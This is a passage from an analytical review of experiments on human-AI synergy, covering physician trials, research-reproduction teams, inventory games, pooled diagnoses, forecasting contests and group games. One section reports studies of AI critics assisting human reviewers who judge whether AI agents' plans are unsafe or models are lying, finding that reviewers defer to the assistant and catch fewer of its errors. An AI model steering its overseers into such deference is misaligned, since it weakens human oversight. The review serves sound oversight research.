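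Feedback has to be accurate and prompt to be useful, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. This seriously limits its use for many collective problems. A doctor may learn within days whether a diagnosis was right, but a government may wait decades to see the effects of a climate policy and never find out what the alternative would have done.

### Physicians with a chatbot

The search for the meta-analysis ended seven months after ChatGPT's release, so few of its experiments can have involved LLM chatbots. Results already showed some sign of improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

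*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 US physicians at the end of 2023. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4, the LLM then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

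The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent over three runs.

This gap looks like severe underreliance, but the trial cannot confirm that, because many of the physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92 per cent. They had to ask for advice, whereas people in the earlier experiments usually saw the system's answer to every case. The AI-only score also depended on clinicians, who had selected and summarised the facts of each case, and on the researchers, who had refined their instructions to GPT-4. Goh and colleagues suggest that training physicians to write such instructions could help them, but did not test this.

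*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, which ran until April 2024 and had a better result. In it, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. The best response to a lump in the lung, for example, may be an immediate biopsy or regular scans, depending on the patient's life expectancy and whether they are likely to return for a follow-up. Panels of experts listed acceptable points for each case.

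Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 per cent on average, compared with 35.7 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 per cent. The physicians' higher scores with GPT-4 show augmentation, but there is no evidence of synergy, which would require them to outperform GPT-4 alone. The interval for the difference between assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone runs from −9 to 7 points, so the assisted physicians could be moderately better or worse.

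The scoring may have favoured GPT-4. It gave credit for acceptable points and did not penalise wrong ones, so longer answers could earn more, and LLMs tend to write at length. The assisted physicians also spent about two minutes more on each case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists the task, the available information, the scoring and how physicians used the chatbot as possible reasons the two trials differ.

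Both trials tested GPT-4 as it was in 2023 and early 2024. Later models would probably score higher on their own, making synergy harder to achieve unless physicians also learned to use them better.

### Researchers checking published results

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people had a clear advantage over the AI. The trial studied teams rather than individuals, comparing teams of about three people who worked with AI to teams of similar size who worked without it. At seven events in 2024, 288 researchers formed 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science article, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further tests of its conclusions.

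The human-only teams used no AI, and the AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of the AI-led teams were not supposed to read the article, data or code themselves. They passed the material to ChatGPT and followed its guidance.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to do so, in minutes | 82 | 93 | 180 |
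| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, the only significant difference between them. A major error is one that could affect the article's claims, such as a mistake in how the code defines a variable.

This is an exception to Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern, since the people were far better than the AI and combining them still brought no gain. AI had little room to help teams reproduce results, because the organisers had chosen results that they could already reproduce with minor adjustments, and nearly every human-only team succeeded. The difference in major errors is harder to explain. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers without AI may have tried harder, while those with it may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT. Participants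 became co-authors of the paper however well they did, so they had no reward for finding more errors.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37 per cent as a lower bound on what AI could do. The AI-led teams were also a poor proxy for an autonomous system, because people had to carry files and error messages back and forth. The trial is therefore weak evidence about later systems that can run and correct code themselves. Its evidence that AI assistance can make people less vigilant may stay relevant longer, although it comes from only twelve articles.

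### A gain in managing stock

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did find synergy. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they managed the stock of a product, deciding each period how much to order before they knew the demand. Unsold stock cost money to store, and any demand they couldn't meet was a lost sale. The demand figures came from real sales.

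Players could always use an algorithm from operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions. It estimated demand from past sales and recommended an order. An LLM could make its own recommendation based on the algorithm's, the season and the product description. Each participant played up to three games, with authority divided differently in each.

| Who placed the orders | Average score |
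|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| LLM with the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Player with the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Player with advice from the algorithm and the LLM | 0.534 |
| LLM, with guidance from the player every four periods | 0.464 |

Players who saw both recommendations and the LLM's reasons earned about 10 per cent more than the better baseline, which was the LLM without a player. In the "human alone" baseline, players still had the algorithm's advice, so the experiment tested what an LLM adds to a person who already has software. It did not measure how well unaided people play.

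Some of the gain came from players catching errors. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit and recommended ordering too little. The LLM sometimes missed this error, and players corrected for it by ordering more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand. The gain disappeared when players could only give the LLM general guidance every four periods.

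People using an LLM can score higher on average than either people alone or the LLM alone, even if none of them beats both their own solo score and the LLM's. Suppose one player would score 0.3 alone, another 0.7, and the LLM 0.5. If the weaker player follows the LLM and the stronger one ignores it, they score 0.5 and 0.7. Their average is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for both the players alone and the LLM alone.

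Baek and colleagues could not check whether each person did better with the LLM than either did alone, because nobody played the same game both with and without it. Instead, they proved a lower bound on the share of people who did. For each player without the LLM, they took the better of the player's score and the LLM's. If 70 per cent of these scores are at or below some level, but only 30 per cent of the assisted players' scores are, then at least 40 per cent of people must gain from the combination. The highest lower bound comes from the level where this difference is largest.

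The bounds for the three games were 60, 30 and 36 per cent. These figures are uncertain because an estimate of this kind can never be negative, and with only about 20 players per game and condition, chance alone will often make it positive. The average gain per person was clearly above zero in only one game, and slightly below zero in another, where the LLM was already strong.

Conditions favoured the combination, because players and the LLM were almost equally good, they made partly different mistakes, and players saw the actual demand after every order. The result fits Berger and colleagues' argument about feedback, but the experiment had no version without feedback, so it could not test that argument. In the part of the study without players, Baek and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, lighter models built for speed and low cost. A stronger LLM might detect missing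 orders by itself and leave players less to correct.

### AI critics for human reviewers

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge whether the systems' outputs are correct and safe, which gets harder as the outputs grow longer and more complex. One response is to give these reviewers an AI assistant. Such reviewing is also a demanding test of synergy, because a reviewer adds something only by catching the AI's mistakes.

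McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in computer code. To obtain code with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each example. Some worked alone, while others started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

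CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did alone. Contractors working with it caught about as many as CriticGPT by itself but reported fewer nonexistent bugs. They often deleted its comments and more rarely added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms. Whether this counts as synergy depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed bug. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could outperform the models they tested.

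Later studies suggest that the form of the assistance matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the factual accuracy of AI outputs. An AI assistant made their judgments more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Combining separate human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence also worked better than using either alone.

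Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found only small gains from combining people and AI on 1,886 items that ranged from general knowledge to detecting deception. On items where the AI had low confidence, people were right 28.4 per cent of the time alone and 38.3 per cent when they saw the AI's two best answers, compared with 37.7 per cent for the AI alone. The 0.6-point gain over the AI came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions rather than overruling wrong ones.

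*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict and compared it with the answers of two LLMs, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

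Without assistance, people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0 per cent. The correlation between human and AI errors was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two LLMs, so people provided more independent information than a second LLM did. However, Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for AI, so the room for improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

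They then tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Human accuracy | Unassisted | With Sonnet's answers | Unassisted | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
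| Items the same LLM got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people became slightly more accurate overall but much worse at catching Gemini's errors. They agreed with the LLMs more often, whether the LLMs were right or wrong. When people saw Sonnet's answers, the share of all items on which they could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7 to about 7 per cent. People correctly recognised 89.7 per cent of unsafe plans on their own, but only 81.2 per cent with Sonnet and 84.9 per cent with Gemini.

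These comparisons are observational, so differences between the people in each condition may account for part of the change. The two methods also used different LLMs, so we can't tell whether the method or the model mattered more. The assistants could not search the web, but the comparison LLMs could on some of the factual questions. This may help explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points with Sonnet's answers.

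Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between human and AI answers across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and forms of assistance. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked with hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The AI's confidence did not predict its errors well enough.

Both forms of assistance showed people the AI's answers before they had made up their minds. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that showing evidence without a verdict would preserve more of people's independence, but Shi and colleagues did not test that design.

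## Pooled judgements and open competitions

People and AI systems can judge the same case separately, and a formula can then combine their answers. This keeps the AI's answers from swaying people, as they did in Shi and colleagues' study, and nobody has to decide case by case whom to trust. But people and AI then can't exchange information, as they could in a team that discusses its cases.

This design is convenient because researchers can take judgements people have already made, run AI systems on the same cases and calculate how groups of any size and mix would have done.

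### Physicians and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) did this with data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on short written cases. One case describes a 40-year-old woman with worsening chest pain, a cough and a fever, whose history mentions recent construction in Ohio. Users enter one diagnosis or a ranked list, then see the correct answer, which the case's author supplied and a panel of medical professionals checked.

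The data contained 40,762 such responses to 2,133 cases. More than half of the physicians were residents, who are still in training. Zöller and colleagues gave the same cases to five LLMs (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B) and asked each to list the five most probable diagnoses in order.

To combine free-text answers, a program has to recognise when two phrases mean the same disease. Zöller and colleagues matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that groups synonyms under one code. Simple word matching worked for 84 per cent of the physicians' diagnoses and 78 per cent of the LLMs'. For the rest, a language model trained on medical text found the entry closest in meaning. Where word matching worked, the two methods agreed 99.4 per cent of the time.

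Each diagnosis then earned one point for a first place on a list, half a point for a second place, a third of a point for a third place and so on. Suppose an LLM lists pneumonia first and asthma second, one physician lists only asthma, and another lists bronchitis first and asthma second. If all three have equal weight, asthma gets two points and the others get one each, so asthma comes first in the combined list even though only one of the three ranked it first.

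The formula also multiplied each member's points by a weight. Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the formula on the rest. A correct diagnosis raised a member's weight more when more of the others were wrong. In a group of six, being the only one to get a case right added five-sixths to a member's weight, while a case that everyone got right added nothing. Each LLM had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases. *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that mixed groups generally beat individual physicians and LLMs even with equal weights.

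Four of the five LLMs did better than the average physician, and the five together outperformed 85 per cent of physicians. Adding a single physician still improved the results of every LLM. Groups of physicians also improved when an LLM was added, and either of the two best LLMs helped them more than another physician did. Both additions enlarge the group by one, so group size cannot explain the LLMs' greater benefit.

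The next table shows how often one party could supply a diagnosis that the other left off its list. The ranges cover the five LLMs.

| Who missed the diagnosis | Share of all cases | Who might supply it | Share of the missed cases in which they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| An LLM | 34–54% | Five physicians | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | An LLM | 31–51% |
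| Five physicians | 22% | An LLM | 17–32% |

One physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51 per cent of all cases, but in at most 38 per cent of those that an LLM had missed. Cases that were hard for the LLMs therefore tended to be hard for physicians too, but their errors overlapped much less than they could have.

Pooling also works better when a question has many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a person and an AI system who are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. SNOMED CT has more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses can be spread across many disorders while correct ones add up. When physicians and LLMs were both wrong, they agreed on the top diagnosis less often than they did overall. LLMs agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, which limits how much a second LLM can replace a physician.

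Zöller and colleagues think the improvement is probably an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases to everyday ones, and the study left out cases with images. The scoring may also have favoured the LLMs, because they always had five attempts, while a physician could stop after one. The LLMs' scores also depended on the wording of their instructions, with GPT-4 listing the correct diagnosis in 53 to 63 per cent of cases.

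Adding a physician improved the best LLM the least, which suggests that the gain would be smaller with today's stronger systems. Pooling is also expensive if every patient needs several doctors. Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting a second physician only when the first disagrees with the LLMs or is unsure.

According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the project behind the study is also developing tools for adapting to climate change. The method needs a shared vocabulary for matching answers and, if the weights are learned, solved cases. Medicine has both, but a city choosing between a sea wall and a managed retreat from the coast has few solved cases to learn from.

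### Predicting which ventures raise money

Pooling had the opposite result in a tournament described in a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The task was to rank 30 technology projects by how much money they would raise on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. No LLM could have known the results, because all the projects began after the LLMs' training data ended and the researchers registered the predictions while the fundraising was still under way.

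The LLMs, managers and investors all worked from summaries of about 500 words that omitted the product's name and the amount raised so far. Each LLM compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and the number of wins determined a project's rank. A crowd of 346 managers shared the same comparisons, each making three. Three investors with business-school training ranked all the projects on camera, without digital help.

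The measure was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| Best LLM (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| Best LLM with best investor | 0.67 |
| Best LLM with GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

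Adding the best human lowered the best LLM's score. Both had equal weight in this combination, so the result depends on their individual scores and on the correlation c between their rankings. It is roughly

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2c)

A result of 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58. The next table shows what the result would have been at other values of c, and what the best possible weights would have achieved.

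| Correlation between the two rankings | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Weighting the investor and Gemini equally was a poor choice because they differed so much in accuracy. But even with the best weights, the investor would have added almost nothing, because Gemini also got right most of what the investor got right. If the investor had used different information, the combination could have beaten Gemini, even if the investor had been no more accurate.

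The physicians were better placed to help, because their accuracy was close to that of the LLMs and they supplied about a third of the diagnoses that an LLM missed. The formula for combining their diagnoses with those of the LLMs also took past performance into account. Csaszar and colleagues rightly warn of an "augmentation trap", in which an organisation makes a forecast worse by adding much less accurate human judgement. But this risk comes from a large skill gap combined with overlapping judgements and careless weighting, and it need not apply elsewhere.

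Their comparison also puts pooling at a disadvantage, because they identified the best LLM only after the results were known. The average LLM had a correlation of about 0.51. The ranking of the LLMs in a second sample of 26 projects correlated only moderately (0.54) with their ranking in the first. Someone who had to choose an LLM in advance might not have chosen Gemini, and pooling would have given some protection against a bad choice. With 30 projects, chance could also account for a fall from 0.74 to 0.67. Even the much larger gap between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

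The ranking of forecasters also depends on the measure. The five projects that the crowd of managers rated highest raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful ones, while the best investor's top five raised only 50 per cent. The crowd confused mediocre projects with one another but recognised most of the big successes, which is what matters to an investor who can fund only five projects. Several LLMs did about as well as the crowd on this measure. Csaszar and colleagues assessed their combinations by rank correlation, so their results do not show whether the crowd could have improved an LLM's top five.

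### A market shared by people and programs

A prediction market is another way to pool judgements. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. The judgements are not independent, because everyone can see the current price. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), researchers traded alongside programs on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study.

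The markets ran in April 2023. The programs, which were not LLMs, were trained on 402 earlier replication attempts, using 41 features of each paper such as its statistical evidence and where it was published. The 97 researchers received the full papers two days in advance and could keep their winnings from one market. There were five studies in each of six fields, but only three fields also had a market without programs.

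The table gives the average distance between the final price and the outcome, which is 1 if the finding replicated and 0 if it did not. A smaller distance means a more accurate forecast.

| Field | People only | People and programs | Programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
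| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |

Across the three fields with all three kinds of market, the average error was 0.443 for people alone, 0.453 for mixed markets and 0.484 for programs alone. In psychology, people alone did far better than the mixed market. These results do not support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed both alternatives.

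The apparent gain in sociology is also doubtful. The paper gives a final price of 0.23 for one study in the people-only market but records the market's prediction as "replicated", which would require a price above 0.5. If the correct price was 0.77, the people-only market's error falls from 0.536 to 0.428, almost the same as the mixed market's.

The programs' forecasts added little. They predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, at prices between 0.61 and 0.76, but only 17 did. Guessing 50 per cent every time would have given an error of 0.5, not much worse than the programs' average. In one psychology study that failed to replicate, people alone put the probability at 17 per cent, the programs put it at 71 per cent, and the mixed market ended at 57 per cent. People were the stronger forecasters here and the programs made the joint forecast worse, the reverse of what happened in the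 venture tournament.

### Scoring probabilities

Forecasting contests commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability of an event is p but reports q, their expected score is

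p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when q equals p, so exaggeration and false modesty both cost points on average.

Whether two forecasters should pool their estimates depends on their scores and on how much they disagree. The Brier score of their average forecast is the mean of their two scores minus a quarter of their mean squared disagreement. Suppose one says 90 per cent, the other says 50 per cent, and the event happens. They score 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. They disagree by 0.4, and a quarter of the square of that is 0.04, so their average forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09.

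If two forecasters have equal scores over many questions, the average of their forecasts beats both of them unless they always agree. If one is better, the average beats that forecaster only when the mean squared difference between their forecasts is more than twice the gap between their scores.

In spring 2026, this condition was fairly hard for people and AI to meet. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports a Brier score of about 0.039 on one set of questions for superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system. If both had answered the same questions, their forecasts would have needed to typically differ by more than 20 percentage points for a plain average to beat the superforecasters. As the gap between their scores narrows, smaller differences between their forecasts are enough.

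### Parity with superforecasters

These scores come from ForecastBench, a continuing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices and conflict records, and half from "market questions", which the institute takes from public forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

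The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it for relevance. Several LLMs then make forecasts, and another LLM examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. On market questions, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

The systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but this does not show that they were equally accurate. The institute tested the assumption that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those of xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead. The institute says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

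The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. Besides objecting to the date, its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. They also had many questions and little time. Each question had about eight forecasters on average, compared with at least 16 in the company's ordinary work. These are good reasons to think ForecastBench understates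 what superforecasters can do, though they do not show by how much.

The company also criticises the choice of questions. Its clients ask about new political situations and emerging risks with little data, whereas some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July so far, can be answered from records. People are more likely to have something to add to a pooled judgement when there are few records.

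Another objection is that forecasts credited to AI alone may draw on human judgement. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the current market price, the correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment suspects that newer systems do something similar. Nobody has shown that the leading systems do, but if so, their forecasts already contain the pooled judgement of the people who trade in those markets. A high rank would then be partly due to a human–AI combination that the leaderboard lists as an AI system.

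Good Judgment supports its case with a Financial Times test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. An AI system that relied heavily on market prices matched the market, and superforecasters did better. In September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100 per cent when the market's estimate was in the low nineties. They were right, but their score of 0 was only slightly better than the 0.0064 they would have received for a forecast of 92 per cent, and a forecaster who says 100 per cent risks the worst possible score. Good Judgment also claims that an AI system anchored to the market cannot avoid repeating the market's overreactions. That may be true of such a system, but developers can also build systems that look for the market's mistakes.

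### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast the answers to questions such as whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Those who stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points.

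Everyone in the Cup answered the same questions in the same months, so it avoids the main weakness of ForecastBench. Because the events were still in the future, it also avoids two kinds of leak that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes in tests on past events. In those tests, an LLM may have learned the outcome in training, or its inputs may contain information from after the forecast date.

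Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning system in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the systems of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The best human forecasters may not have entered the Cup, so its result does not prove that AI has overtaken them. In July, Good Judgment noted that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten LLMs by a wide margin in all of its quarterly contests. These professionals are a more select group than the Cup's entrants, so both results may be right.

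The Cup also does not compare AI with people working without it. Human forecasters already use AI for research, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, treats his firm's system as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. The people in third and fourth place may also have used AI. To test for synergy, an organiser would have to record who used AI and enter the same systems without human help.

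### Adding AI forecasts to market prices

A more direct test combines an AI system's forecast with a market price. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster*, a report from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater. Their LLM-based system searches the news, makes several forecasts of the same event and reconciles them. On questions from prediction markets with active trading, the system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone.

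This is synergy if the price represents human judgement. But programs also trade in these markets and many human traders consult LLMs, so the price is no longer purely human. The result shows that the system had information the market had not fully used, but not how much of the market's accuracy came from unaided people.

Trading profits are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market price. According to the Hindustan Times, the company's $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6 per cent since June. That gain could be luck, since it covers only a few months of one company's trading. The newspaper also mentions a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but such stories are about the winners among a great many traders.

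Market prices are more practical than superforecasters as the human part of a combined forecast, because they cost almost nothing to look up. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if superforecasters would improve an AI forecast slightly, many organisations would find the gain too expensive, though it could be worth paying for in a decision about war or a pandemic.

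### Long-range and conditional questions

Most of these results concern events within a few months. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but few of the long-range ones have an answer yet. By the time a ten-year forecast can be scored, the system that made it will be out of date. Riviere thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, although capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

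Many collective problems also require conditional forecasts, such as how much flood damage a city should expect with a barrier and without it. Nobody can score both forecasts, because only one future will happen. Scoring only the forecasts whose conditions are met gives a distorted picture, because governments tend to choose measures they expect to succeed. A forecaster can have an excellent Brier score on ordinary questions and still misjudge the effect of a policy.

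People may contribute more by choosing the questions. Good Judgment reports that LLMs in its trials still struggled to write clear questions on complex topics. Some of the questions relied on data that did not exist, and others had ambiguous criteria for deciding the answer. Csaszar and colleagues also expect human contributions to be most valuable in framing the question and acting on the forecast. Their tournament did not test this because the researchers gave everyone the same question.

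### Freestyle chess

The best-known victory by a human–computer team came in a 2005 chess tournament, eight years after IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The website Playchess held the "freestyle" tournament, in which people could compete with any combination of teammates and computers. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, that several groups of grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two American amateurs who used three computers at once.

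Kasparov attributed their success to how they directed the programs to examine critical positions in depth. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone. He found it more surprising that they could also beat strong players who had a machine but a worse process.

This is a plausible reading of one tournament, but he inferred the quality of the process from the result. A stricter test would have run the same three programs for the same time, with an automatic rule choosing among their moves. The difference between the amateurs' results and the rule's would then show what the amateurs contributed. Chess programs in 2005 were also much weaker than today's and had more flaws for a person to notice.

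Human–computer teams still seemed to have an advantage nine years later. Kevin Kelly's *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (2014) reported that such teams won 53 games in a freestyle tournament that year, while programs playing alone won 42. These totals do not show how many games each side played or against whom, so they cannot establish which was stronger.

Correspondence chess offers more recent evidence. Its international federation lets players use chess programs and gives them days to consider a move. Players can compare programs, choose which lines to explore and overrule a recommendation. Almost all games between the top players now end in draws. Good play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so a player who accepted all of a strong program's moves would also draw nearly every game. Programs still misjudge a few blocked positions in which one side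 has more pieces but cannot make progress. A person may recognise these sooner, but such positions are too rare to affect the results much.

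## Group experiments on search, coordination and shared resources

Group members have to build on one another's ideas, coordinate their actions and sometimes give up a private gain for the common good. Researchers have studied these tasks in short online games, with AI either playing alongside people or setting the rules for them.

### Searching for a hidden word

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to guess a hidden word such as "compass" or "satellite". A program scored each guess by how close its meaning was to the target, based on how people use words in large collections of text. A player made ten guesses, and the next player saw only the best guess so far and its score. The game ended after ten rounds, or 100 guesses.

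People played every round in some groups, and the LLM Gemini 2.5 Flash did in others. In mixed groups, Li and colleagues randomly assigned each round to a person or Gemini, and did not tell people that AI might be involved. Each kind of group played about 200 games. The table gives the best score in each round, averaged over all rounds.

| Players | Average best score |
|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 87.8 |
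| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini only | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |

Mixed groups also scored significantly higher than human-only groups, so the result counts as synergy. But human-only groups improved sharply around the seventh and eighth rounds and had caught up by the end. The mixed groups' advantage was therefore speed, which would matter most to a group that can make only a few attempts.

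Gemini nearly always tried words close in meaning to the guess it received, even when that guess had scored badly. In the "compass" games, its guesses clustered in groups of related words, such as musical instruments. People were more likely to try a quite different word after a poor score. Gemini did no better when it could see all the earlier guesses or when the researchers made its output more random.

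Li and colleagues conclude that people and AI benefit from each other, but only Gemini's scores rose in mixed groups. People scored about the same as in human-only groups, though they tried a wider range of words. So the mixed groups' lead must have come from the rounds in which Gemini refined promising guesses, many of which people had found.

Groups that mixed Gemini with GPT-5.1 improved on Gemini-only groups by about a third as much as groups that mixed Gemini with people. Some of the benefit of adding people therefore came from having two different kinds of player. A better AI-only group may be possible, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was a lightweight model from 2025 and none of the control experiments instructed it to abandon a guess that scored badly.

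### Breaking a deadlock

A group can get stuck even when its members agree on the goal. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) studied this with a colouring game. Each player occupied one point in a network of 20 and had to choose a colour different from all their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes, and each player's bonus of up to $3 shrank the longer the group took.

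In a simple example, four players in a line each choose red or blue and must differ from their neighbours. Their colours are red, blue, blue, red, so the two in the middle clash. No single change reduces the number of clashes, and each player has a reason to wait for someone else to move. If the second player switches to red, they clash with the first player instead, but the first can then switch to blue, which solves the puzzle.

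Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people for 230 groups and gave three places in most groups to bots. The bots were simple programs that chose the colour with the fewest clashes, though some chose at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots were at the centre of the network, at its edge or in random positions.

Shirado and Christakis report that bots placed centrally in a network and acting with a little randomness cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent. The effect was largest on hard puzzles. People also changed how they played with one another, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' neighbours.

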